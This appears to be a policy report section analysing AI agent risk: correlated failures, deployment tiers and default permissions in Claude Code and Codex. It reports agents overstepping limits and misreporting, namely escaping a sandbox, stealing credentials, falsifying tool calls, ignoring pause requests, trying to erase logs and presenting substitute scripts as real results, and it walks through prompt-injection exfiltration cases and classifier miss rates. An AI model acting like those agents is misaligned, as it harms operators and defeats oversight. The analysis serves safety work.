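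Suppose a model never uses outside files when it suspects a test, and it suspects one in 43% of scenarios. If it used outside files in 3% of all scenarios, it would be using them in 5.3% of those where it didn't suspect a test. If it suspected a test in 90% of scenarios, that rate would be 30%. The 3% is invented, so neither result is an estimate for Mythos 5.2, but under this assumption, the overall rate understates the rate in unsuspected scenarios more as suspicion becomes more common.

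Suspicion could also push the figure in the other direction, because a model might behave worse in an obvious test than it would at work. In Anthropic's four incidents, the models had been told that nothing around them was real, which may have made them more willing to attack. Running the same scenarios with more and less realistic settings would show whether suspicion makes models behave better or worse overall.

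### How scale changes the risk

One developer can run thousands of copies of the same model, and they may all fail in the same way. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of making a serious mistake on a given day. On average, ten will fail, whether or not their failures are linked. The spread around that average is:

Standard deviation = √(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

Here n is the number of agents, p is each agent's chance of failing, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' failures. If the failures are independent, ρ is 0 and the standard deviation is about 3, so 40 failures in one day would be extremely unlikely. If ρ is 0.1, the standard deviation is about 32. Most days may still have few failures, but a day with 40 or even 100 is no longer surprising, and it would overwhelm a company that had prepared only for the average.

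The agents in the July attack behaved unusually alike. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined it. Most of them ran on the same model, but they also had similar tasks and read the same messages. It isn't possible to tell from this incident how much each factor contributed.

The agents also imitated one another. OpenAI lists adopting other agents' goals as one of four patterns of misaligned behaviour that contributed to the incident. METR found that most of the information and ideas agents shared on the board were ways to cheat. The methods for falsifying tool calls spread after the agents that developed them posted them there. Harmless habits also spread, such as one agent's way of organising messages, which another agent copied about seven minutes after it appeared.

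These observations don't show how much imitation added to the cheating. METR's analysis covers only agents that used the board, and many of them were already looking for a way to cheat when they found the board. Some might have cheated just as much without it.

Communication also lets all the agents use what one of them discovers. Suppose 1,000 agents are looking for a gap in a sandbox, and each has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of finding it. There is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. Only about one agent is likely to get out on its own, but if it can tell the others how, all 1,000 may escape.

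But larger groups of agents don't always work well together. OpenAI says some agents in the July attack blocked one another's work and ignored requests to pause. Some of the experiments agents proposed on the board also ended other agents' runs without achieving anything.

The evidence for cascades across markets or public services is much weaker. Stein warns that a bank run could occur if many financial agents withdrew money at once, and that agents able to make phone calls could flood emergency lines. Each withdrawal or call might be legitimate on its own. Stein considers these risks mostly theoretical. The July attack spread among agents at one company and reached several outside services, but it did not set off a chain of failures among other organisations' agents.

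### Does limited access contain a capable model?

One view is that an agent's access limits how much harm it can do, so restricting that access contains even a badly aligned model. Stein argues that an agent's tendency to misbehave comes from its model, but its tools determine whether that tendency leads to harmful actions. An agent that can only analyse data may deceive its user, but it can't delete a database itself.

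Some of what happened in July supports this view. Many agents aimed to erase evidence from the records of their earlier actions, but METR found no sign that any had succeeded by 13 July. When Hugging Face revoked the stolen credentials, the remaining agents lost access, and one reported on the message board that its key no longer worked.

The opposing view is that a capable model with any general-purpose tool can widen its own access. OpenAI's agents started in a sandbox with no direct internet connection and ended with administrator access at two companies. OpenAI had closed their first routes out before the attack, but according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), the agents rebuilt the message board by a completely different method two days later.

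US government advice draws on both views. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommends least privilege and strict limits on network access and communication between agents. It also tells developers to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".

Both sides can accept that an agent cannot damage what it cannot affect, but they disagree about whether an operator can know in advance what an agent will be able to affect. The July attack suggests that operators cannot know this when a capable model is connected to complicated software. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents found weaknesses that nobody had known about.

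The agents in this attack still had access to shared services, so it doesn't show that every form of isolation would fail. A computer with no outside connection would have been much harder to escape, but it couldn't be used to answer email or update a live website. Weaker models may also be easier to contain, since some earlier models couldn't complete an attack on a simulated network without specialised tools. Limits on access are therefore least dependable for the capable, well-connected agents that companies most want to use.

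Extra barriers help most if someone notices when the first one fails and stops the agents before they reach the next. OpenAI recommends several independent barriers on the grounds that agents would have to get past all of them at once. If three barriers each had an independent one in ten chance of failing, all three would fail only once in a thousand cases. But agents can get past barriers one at a time, as they did over several days in July, when they also shared what they learned.

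Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had several chances to do this. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity, and on-call staff traced it to ExploitGym but advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI believes that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the company improved the monitoring after it knew what to look for.

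## Should deployment tiers follow what a system can reach?

Deployment tiers should follow what a system can reach when the main danger is an accident or a hijacked agent, because reach limits how much damage such a failure can do. For deliberate misuse, tiers also have to follow the model's capabilities. A person planning a biological attack may gain more from a model that reads and explains than from one that can edit a database. The leading developers' schemes start from capability, and tool access affects the tier only indirectly.

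### Capability, autonomy and permissions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts models by measured capability in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Its two levels are High and Critical. A model is High in biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then have matching safeguards in place before releasing the model.

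Astra became the first OpenAI model to reach Critical in cybersecurity in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that "with the right tools and access" the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The rating describes what Astra could do with good tools, whatever tools a customer gives it. A document search product built on Astra would have the same rating as an Astra agent with a shell.

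Capability levels also distinguish less well between products as models improve. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI began planning as though every new model could reach the High level in cybersecurity. By August 2026, it was treating the new models used for everyday ChatGPT conversations, including free users' conversations, as High in both cybersecurity and biology.

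GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's original 2023 policy also tied safeguards to capability levels. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. OpenAI is replacing its framework too. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company began the rewrite because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds.

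Tiers can instead follow autonomy. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng, McDonald and Zhang define five levels by the role left to the user:

1. **Operator:** The user directs the work, and the agent helps when asked.
2. **Collaborator:** The user and the agent plan and carry out the work together.
3. **Consultant:** The agent leads and asks for the user's preferences and expertise.
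4. **Approver:** The agent works alone but stops for obstacles and risky steps.
5. **Observer:** The agent never waits for the user, who can only watch or switch it off.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability and from the setting in which the agent works, so a developer can place the same model at any of these levels. The scale doesn't measure the consequences of an agent's mistakes. An agent that sorts holiday photographs unattended is at level 5, while one that asks before each bank transfer is at level 4.

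A company could base its permissions scheme on the NIST grid of read and write permissions in trusted and untrusted environments. NIST offers the grid as a shared vocabulary and doesn't assign safeguards to its cells, so the company would have to add them. For example, it might let a read-only agent in a trusted environment run freely, but require a sandbox and human approval for an agent that can write in an untrusted one. Some participants in NIST's workshop suggested combining several taxonomies, which would let a company add autonomy or reversibility to the grid.

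### How far tools changed ChatGPT agent's tier

ChatGPT agent is the closest public case of tool access moving a product into a higher tier. Launched in July 2025, it was OpenAI's first product with a High rating for biological risk (Fortune, 2025). It combined a web browser, a research tool, a terminal for running code and connections to services such as Google Drive.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) presents the High safeguards as a precaution and doesn't give the tools as the main reason for the rating. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but earlier models were already "on the cusp" of the High level and the new one was slightly better. OpenAI reasoned that several small improvements could together carry a model over the threshold.

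Outside testing suggests tools contributed to the improvement. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that the agent performed about as well as OpenAI's earlier model o3 on most tasks, but better on tasks that required finding and comparing many sources. On ten very hard questions that depended on a thorough literature search, the agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only ten questions and SecureBio had picked ones that o3 usually got wrong.

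An apparent change to the product during testing provided another clue. The agent stopped making long chains of searches and calculations and began to answer after a single step of about 15 seconds. Its scores on two other sets of biology questions then fell below o3's. But it was also reasoning for less time, so the loss of tool use may not explain the whole drop.

Other results suggest that tools played a smaller role. Seven experts judged the agent roughly as good as a specialist at answering questions and troubleshooting, but weaker at tasks that required it to act, such as operating biological design software. In SecureBio's test, the agent couldn't install one such program, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the program's results. Its cybersecurity rating also stayed below High, with scores close to o3's, even though it had a terminal and a browser.

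The tools that mattered for biology were therefore mainly for searching and reading. The NIST grid classes web research as read-only, so a scheme based on permissions alone would have ranked it among the less risky kinds of access. The High safeguards did cover the agent's tools, since OpenAI's monitors scanned its tool calls as well as the user's messages and the final answers.

OpenAI handled the risks of the agent's actions separately from the tier. At launch, for example, the agent's terminal could use the network only to download images, certain datasets and related information. A month later, OpenAI also treated the reasoning model in GPT-5 as High for biology, so a High rating no longer indicated that a product was an agent.

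### Tool access in the EU code of practice

European rules give tool access a more formal role. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". It presumes a model does if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission can also designate other models, and its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists access to tools among the criteria. Tool access could therefore help bring a model under these duties even if its training fell below the threshold.

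A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how companies can meet the duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on systemic risk, which names three groups of risk sources besides the wider context:

- Capabilities are what a model can do, such as finding security flaws or using a computer.
- Propensities are what it tends to do, such as deceiving people or ignoring the law.
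- Affordances are what its configuration and surroundings allow, including access to tools, computing power, other AI systems and critical infrastructure.

The ability to use tools is thus a capability, while access to them is an affordance. A model may be very good at operating a database without having access to one. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes the attention to all three groups as an improvement on what companies were already doing.

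The code nevertheless requires companies to define their risk tiers by capabilities. They may add propensities, risk estimates or "other suitable metrics", which could include tool access, but they can comply without including it. A company has to consider affordances when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, because that decision must take account of its whole analysis. It could therefore reach different decisions about a chat assistant and an agent in the same capability tier.

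Adding tools can also reopen the decision. Under the code of practice, a company must update its report to the EU's AI Office if it has reason to believe that a change, such as "access to additional tools", has materially undermined its case that the risk is acceptable. If the company made the change deliberately, it must finish a new risk assessment before releasing the change. For example, a developer that had justified a chat assistant partly on the grounds that it can't run code would have to reassess the risk before giving it a shell.

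### Six agencies set a ceiling

Cybersecurity agencies have been more cautious in their advice to organisations that use agents. On 1 May, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced guidance it wrote with the Australian Signals Directorate and four other agencies. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems.

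This amounts to two tiers with a limit between them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend controls to stop an agent approved for low-risk work from moving into riskier activities by itself. Within the low-risk tier, they advise organisations to widen an agent's access and autonomy in phases, and to reduce both again if the agent fails. The agencies therefore base access on an agent's record, which can change while its capability rating would stay the same.

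The same guidance notes that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, so some organisations already appear to exceed the ceiling. The advice has no legal force of its own, and organisations have to adapt it to their own tolerance for risk. One company might consider updating a PocketOS customer's reservation routine, while another might consider it sensitive. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), last modified in September, kept the ceiling after the Hugging Face attack.

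### Four systems under each scheme

Suppose the company with 2,500 customers runs four systems on the same model, which its developer rates High in both biology and cybersecurity.

- A document search assistant answers employees' questions from a collection of routine company documents.
- A web research agent reads public websites and checks with the user about what to look for. It has no access to company data.
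- A coding agent works overnight in a test repository, inside a sandbox with no credentials or network connection.
- A database agent can change or delete live customer records, but an employee has to approve each command.

| System | Capability | Autonomy | NIST grid | Worst likely direct loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document search | High | Level 1 | Read only, trusted | A wrong answer |
| Web research | High | Level 3 | Read only, untrusted | A misleading report |
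| Coding agent | High | Level 5 | Write, trusted | A ruined test copy |
| Database agent | High | Level 4 | Write, trusted | Every customer record |

The capability rating can't rank these systems because they share a model. The autonomy scale puts the coding agent at the top, although that agent can damage only a copy. The NIST grid correctly separates the two agents that can write from the two that can't, but it puts the test repository and the live database in the same cell. Only the last column, which reflects reach and reversibility, singles out the database agent.

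A rough calculation shows how misleading the autonomy ranking could be. Suppose the unattended coding agent makes ten mistakes in 1,000 tasks, and each costs $200 to fix, or $2,000 in total. Approval reduces the database agent's mistakes to one in 1,000 tasks, but that mistake costs $50,000, which is 25 times the coding agent's total. Approval would have to reduce the database agent's mistakes to one in 25,000 tasks to make the losses equal. These figures are invented, but we can't assume that approval will prevent enough mistakes to offset a large difference in reach.

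Autonomy still matters for comparing agents with the same reach. The database agent would be more dangerous if nobody had to approve its commands. Its autonomy level may also change without anyone redesigning it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists automation bias in code review and eroding oversight among the ways risk can grow in the organisation around a model. If the employee starts approving every command without reading it, an agent classified as level 4 is operating close to level 5.

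The ranking changes again if the user is malicious. Someone looking for help with a pathogen would get little from the company's customer database but might get a lot from the web research agent. That agent ranks near the bottom by its direct effects, so only the capability rating would require safeguards against this kind of misuse.

No single ranking works for all these dangers, so it makes sense to tie different safeguards to capability, reach and autonomy. Capability can determine what the model must refuse and how closely its developer monitors users. Reach can determine the sandbox, backups and credentials, and autonomy can determine how often a person has to review the work. Averaging the three into one score would hide these differences. An employee watching a screen reduces the database agent's risk only if that employee actually stops the mistakes.

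### When customers add tools

A developer can't know at release every tool customers will connect. If someone adds an MCP server for email to the document search assistant six months later, the assistant could send confidential documents to outsiders, and a tier based on its original tools would be wrong.

The six agencies illustrate the problem with a hypothetical procurement agent. An organisation gives the agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only when it is first deployed. An attacker later takes over a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, inherits its privileges, and can change contracts and approve payments. The tool would have been placed in a low tier if assessed by itself, despite its connection to a high-tier agent.

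These cases support assigning a tier to each deployment and reviewing it whenever the tools or credentials change. The organisation running the agent is best placed to do this. The EU code can also require a developer to reassess a model when its use or its integration into other systems changes materially, though one customer connecting it to email would rarely count as a material change.

A developer that hosts a model can see part of what customers have added, because each request includes the tools' names and descriptions. It could detect that a chat assistant now has a tool called "run_query", but it couldn't tell from the description whether the tool logs in with a read-only account or an administrator's password. The developer can therefore enforce broad tiers based on kinds of tools, but finer tiers depend on information that only the customer has.

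### Grading a shell

Fine distinctions between tools matter little once an agent has a shell. A company might put reading files, editing files and sending data in separate tiers, but a shell can do all three.

A scheme based on reach can handle this by grading the account and sandbox the shell runs in. The coding agent in the test repository could then stay in a low tier as long as its sandbox contains it.

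However, a capable model may get out of its sandbox, as in the Hugging Face attack, so its reach depends partly on its capability. A cautious scheme would therefore set an agent's tier by what it could affect if one barrier failed. An agent in a test repository should not be in the lowest tier if that failure would let it affect a live database.

OpenAI has moved in this direction for unreleased models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August the company tightened sandboxing, network access and permissions across its research systems, and paused its largest planned training run of this kind while it did so. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided the safeguards into research, internal deployment and external deployment stages.

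The stages partly follow access, since each exposes the model to different systems and people. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI trains models without an internet connection, and training stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order.

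Stopping an agent within 35 seconds is fast enough to interrupt an attack that takes days, like the one in July, but it would not protect a database from a single command. The agent that deleted a developer's live files in September was fast enough to delete about 16,400 files in that time. Being able to stop an agent quickly therefore doesn't remove the need to keep irreversible actions out of its reach.

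### Models that anyone can download

A developer can't enforce tiers on people who run an open-weight model on their own computers, because they can connect any tool, remove the safeguards and ignore the developer's terms. The EU code reflects this by listing a model's release strategy, and how easily people can remove its safeguards, among the sources of systemic risk. One of its suggested precautions is to withhold the weights at first.

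For open-weight models, capability tiers matter most before release, since that is the developer's last chance to refuse access. If a model is rated High after its weights are public, the developer can warn people but can't recall the copies.

Reach tiers don't depend on the developer in the same way. A bank can limit payments and a hosting company can delay deletions without knowing which model sent the request. The six agencies' advice also applies whatever model an organisation uses. If the company with 2,500 customers replaced its hosted model with a downloaded one, the database would still block deletions from an account that may only archive records.

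Attackers who bring their own model and tools won't follow a deployment tier, so the victim's permissions and security have to limit the damage. Open-weight models are therefore a serious objection to relying on developers' tiers, but a weaker objection to tiers that the owners of databases, bank accounts and servers enforce.

### The cost to harmless uses

Broad tiers can impose the same restrictions on dangerous and harmless work. OpenAI tested one of ChatGPT agent's biology monitors on deliberately difficult examples, where it had to identify weapons-related content and detailed help with risky research. The monitor caught 84% of this content, but about 35% of what it flagged was something else. The share of false alarms could be quite different in everyday use. OpenAI had set the monitors to miss as little as possible and accepted that they would sometimes block safe uses.

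OpenAI planned a trusted access programme that would give vetted customers in fields such as biodefence detailed answers about research with both helpful and harmful uses. The model would still refuse to help with weapons. This makes the restrictions less of a burden for established laboratories, but a student or a small company may find it harder to qualify.

The six agencies' ceiling could rule out even more useful work. A hospital that followed it strictly would not use an agent with patients' records, even if the agent could only read them and a doctor checked every answer. The agencies point out that simpler solutions, including getting rid of a low-value process altogether, may carry less risk for repetitive tasks. That is sensible advice for unnecessary paperwork, but it doesn't help with work that is sensitive and necessary.

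Tiers based on reach let customers reduce the burden by giving up access they don't need. If the company gives its database agent a credential that can only archive records, the agent could move to a lower tier with fewer approvals. If tiers were based on capability, the company would have to switch to a weaker model to get the same relief, which might make more mistakes with the same database.

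## Which default settings limit the damage, and at what cost?

The most reliable defaults work even when nobody is paying attention. Examples are a sandbox around the agent's files, a credential that can't delete anything, and backups under a separate account. Asking a person to approve each action is weaker, because people accept nearly every request. With all these settings, some tasks fail or take longer, and users who tire of a restriction often switch it off.

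### What each setting changes

Each setting lowers at least one factor of expected harm, and several lower the same one.

| Setting | How it works | Factor it lowers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only start | The agent needs permission before it changes anything | Chance of completion | Work stops at the first edit |
| Sandboxed files | The operating system refuses changes outside chosen folders | Chance of completion, damage | Programs that need other folders fail |
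| Network off, or only listed sites | Software blocks all other connections | Chance that data leaks, and exposure to hidden instructions | The agent can't download what it needs |
| Short-lived credential for one task | The key opens only what the task needs, then expires | Damage | Someone has to set it up, and long tasks may outlast it |
| Approval before irreversible actions | The harness holds the call until someone agrees | Chance of completion | Waiting |
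| Delayed deletion | The system hides data now and erases it later | Share not recovered | Extra storage, and slower removal of private data |
| Backups the agent can't touch | A separate account controls the copies | Share not recovered | Extra storage |

Limits on file access and network access depend on each other. Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, as it stood in May 2026, explains that an agent with unrestricted network access could send out private keys, while one with unrestricted file access could alter the system to regain network access. At that time, commands in Claude Code's sandbox could change files only in the working folder but could read almost the whole computer.

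Users can let an agent edit files without letting it delete them. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, written after April 2026, describes three ways to share a folder with Claude Cowork, the company's desktop agent for office work: read only, read and write, and read and write without deleting. With the last option, the agent may still destroy a file's contents by overwriting them, so it works best when earlier versions are kept.

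A list of approved websites can still let an attacker steal files if the attacker has an account on one of those sites. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers, so their address was on its list. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could contain hidden instructions and an attacker's key to the same service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account, and the network filter let them through because the address was approved. Anthropic fixed this by accepting only requests that carry the session's own token.

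OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a network policy for the company's own staff that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

Keeping credentials away from the agent protects them even when the user gives it a malicious prompt by mistake. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into pasting such a prompt into Claude Code. It looked like routine setup instructions, but it also asked Claude to read the user's cloud password file and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. A filter that checks whether an action matches the user's request would not have flagged this, because the user had pasted the request. A sandbox that hid the file or blocked the address would have stopped the theft.

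Cowork keeps the user's credentials outside the virtual machine, a simulated computer in which the agent's code runs. For each session, the machine gets a token with fewer rights, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's own login. The cloud version of Codex supplies passwords only while it sets up the work environment and removes them before the agent starts, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* as of 7 June 2026.

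### Claude Code and Codex at first start

The two leading coding agents have different defaults. Codex starts inside a sandbox and asks a person before acting outside it. Claude Code starts without a sandbox, and a second model, called a classifier, reviews its riskier actions.

| | Claude Code, 24 November 2026 | Codex on a user's computer, 7 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without review | Reading files and editing them in the project folder | Reading files, and editing or running commands in the project folder |
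| Sandbox for commands | Off (as of 21 October) | On |
| Network | No fixed limit, but the classifier reviews commands that use it | Off for commands |
| Who reviews riskier actions | The classifier | The user |
| What one switch turns off | The classifier and nearly all requests for approval | The sandbox and all requests for approval |

Claude Code used to ask before most edits, commands and network connections. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that, from 14 August, new sessions on individual and team plans would start in auto mode, which uses the classifier. By 24 November, Anthropic had extended this default to every plan for people using the current version in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Organisations that have applied its settings for US health privacy law still start in manual mode.

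The November rules for auto mode block many actions that are hard to reverse, such as changing a live database's structure, deleting cloud storage in bulk and destroying files that existed before the session. The user can lift many of these blocks by naming the exact action. The classifier also enforces the user's own limits, such as "don't push", which means Claude shouldn't upload its changes. But it rereads the conversation each time to find these limits, so they can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. A written deny rule still applies after the conversation is shortened.

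Codex's starting permissions depend partly on whether someone can undo its edits. In June, OpenAI recommended letting it edit folders that have a version history and starting it in read-only mode in those that don't. The sandbox also makes the stored history read-only. The same protection would have helped the developer whose agent, Claude Code, deleted Git's stored file contents in September. Codex's web search used saved copies of pages by default, which reduces exposure to newly planted instructions.

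Later changes kept this basic design. On 3 September, OpenAI still recommended asking for approval for most tasks, and users could select automatic review or full access only after enabling them in the desktop app's settings. *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI removed a stricter Codex policy, which required approval for every command not known to be safe. It suggests using read-only mode with approval on request instead.

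Both products have a switch with "dangerously" in its name that turns off most protection. With the switch on, Claude Code still requires approval to delete the home folder or another critical location, and it refuses the deletion if nobody responds within two minutes. Users can turn off this last check too, with a separate setting, `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS`.

A browser agent needs the network, so its limits have to apply to particular sites and data. When Claude Code controls Chrome in auto mode, the November rules let it open any address the user has named, but block actions that could send page contents, passwords or cookies to another site. Cookies can keep a person logged in, so someone who steals one may be able to get into the account without a password.

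Cowork is for people who may not be able to read shell commands. Anthropic reasons that people who can't judge a command can't supervise it, so it relies less on their approval. Cowork's code runs in a virtual machine and can reach only the folders the user shares and the services the user connects.

### Why people approve almost everything

Claude Code users approved 97% of permission requests, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if only 3% of the commands were bad, so this doesn't prove that users were careless. But they rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them before starting work. Plans are rarer and easier to judge than single commands, though people may reject a plan because they dislike the design rather than because it is dangerous.

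Frequent approval requests weaken users' attention because careful reading so rarely seems to matter. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and each takes ten seconds to read properly, a user would spend almost three hours reading harmless commands for each dangerous one. Approving without reading usually does no harm and gets the user back to work sooner, so it becomes a habit, known as approval fatigue.

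In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, a research company hired 1,053 testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that they were being evaluated, but not what for. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Fatigue explains only part of this failure, since the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Some may not have understood the commands, and others may have cared less because the test environment held none of their own files. A developer protecting a company's live database might do better, so the decline in testers' performance during a session is more informative than their overall approval rate.

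Many users stop reviewing individual actions. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them. Among people with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. These experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

Anthropic sees the interruptions as a sign that experienced users still supervise the agent but step in only when something looks wrong. That kind of supervision could plausibly catch a task that goes off course over several minutes, but it doesn't help with a command that deletes a database in seconds. Turns may also last longer when nobody has to approve each step, which gives users more time to interrupt.

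By August, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. As of June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a permission prompt. Many of these rules cover every Python or JavaScript program, which allows almost anything, because the agent can write a program that deletes files and then run it. Auto mode ignores these broad rules so that the classifier still checks the commands.

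### How sandboxes and automatic review reduce interruptions

A sandbox limits what commands can affect, so software can run more of them without asking the user for permission. Anthropic found that adding a sandbox to Claude Code cut permission requests by 84%. Users who see fewer requests might read each one more carefully.

Automatic review further reduces requests for human approval by having a model decide whether to approve an action. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes this Codex feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox stays the same. OpenAI found that sessions with this feature stopped for a person about 200 times less often than those with manual approval.

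In OpenAI's own use of Codex, the reviewer approved 99.1% of requests to go beyond the sandbox. Of all actions, including those that stayed inside the sandbox, 99.93% went ahead. These figures imply that only about 8% of actions needed review (0.07% of all actions blocked ÷ 0.9% of requests rejected). Most of the saving in attention therefore came from the sandbox, and the reviewer handled the rest. A high approval rate shows that the reviewer rarely blocks actions, but it doesn't show how many dangerous actions the reviewer approves.

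Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives more detail about the errors of an early version that used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the classifier. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and removes tool results because they may contain hidden instructions.

The classifier first quickly decides whether to allow or block each action it receives. If it decides to block, it checks the action again with more careful reasoning. On 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees, the quick check alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. The second check reduced this to 0.4%.

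But the second look also let through a larger share of the dangerous actions. On 52 real cases in which Claude had exceeded its instructions, the quick check missed 6.6% and the full system missed 17%. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

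In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The testers refused only six that it allowed, so having a person check after the classifier would have raised the total only to 943. Anthropic sells the product. It also describes the commands as clearly dangerous, so they may have been easier for a classifier to catch than a plausible misunderstanding would be. Even so, a gap of 75 percentage points is too large to dismiss.

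The evidence from real sessions is weaker. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they can't be used to estimate the risk in an ordinary session.

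How often attacks succeed depends on the underlying model as well as the reviewer. In tests Trajectory Labs ran for Anthropic in July 2026, prompt injections against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with automatic review. Attacks on recent Claude models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average even with permission checks off, so auto mode had little left to prevent. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

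Anthropic says auto mode shouldn't replace careful human review of high-stakes changes to live systems. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Anthropic also warns policymakers against requiring approval for every action. Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, but the evidence on approval fatigue supports its position. A rule that required approval only for rare, irreversible actions would be easier to defend.

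### When protection gets in the way

Some software can't run in a sandbox. In May 2026, Anthropic listed Docker, a program for packaging and running software, as incompatible with Claude Code's sandbox and suggested an exception that lets all Docker commands run outside it. By 21 October, Anthropic was warning that an exception this broad applies to everything the tool can do, and that the tool runs with the user's full access.

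The fallback settings also favour finishing the task. As of October, if Claude Code's sandbox couldn't start, commands ran without it unless someone had changed a setting. When the sandbox blocked a command, Claude could ask to rerun it outside the sandbox. A user who had already allowed that type of command would not be asked. A company that relies on the sandbox for security has to turn off both behaviours.

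Claude Code's sandbox, like Codex's, covers only shell commands. Even Claude's own file-editing tools run outside it, so a company may need to put the whole agent in a virtual machine. Cowork's virtual machine contained Claude, but it also blocked the security software that companies use to monitor their computers. Anthropic partly addressed this by letting administrators retrieve logs afterwards, which doesn't replace live monitoring.

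Even a low rate of false alarms adds up over a long task. If a classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and the errors are independent, an agent that takes 200 actions has a 55% chance of at least one wrong block. Usually the agent just tries another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Manual approval can delay work for hours. An agent that stops for permission at 7 p.m. may do nothing until someone arrives the next morning. Anthropic reports that employees of its business customers who use auto mode propose about 25% more code changes. The most productive programmers may also be the quickest to adopt auto mode, so it may not have caused the whole difference.

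The most serious drawback of strict default settings is that users turn them off. Suppose a strict setting stops 95% of harmful actions but half of users disable it, while a milder one stops 85% and 5% disable it. If the users who disable a setting do similar work to those who keep it, the strict setting stops about 48% of harmful actions overall and the milder one about 81%. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode partly because constant approval requests were pushing its engineers towards bypassing all checks.

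Switching off the checks can be reasonable. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, as of September 2026, recommended doing so only inside an isolated container or virtual machine. Some of the sessions that started without checks may have run in one, but the published figure doesn't separate them from sessions on an ordinary laptop.

### From full control to proposed changes

The company with 2,500 customers could apply least privilege to its database agent in stages. At each stage, the agent gets the same request to remove inactive customers and wrongly selects 1,840 customers, including the 300 on annual contracts.

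| The agent's rights | What the mistake does | What the agent can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator | Deletes 1,840 customers | Nothing is out of reach, including permissions and other tables |
| Read and write customer records | Deletes 1,840 customers | Change permissions or other tables |
| Read and archive customer records | Hides 1,840 customers until someone restores them | Delete or rewrite a record |
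| Read customer records and propose changes | Creates a bad proposal | Change any customer record |

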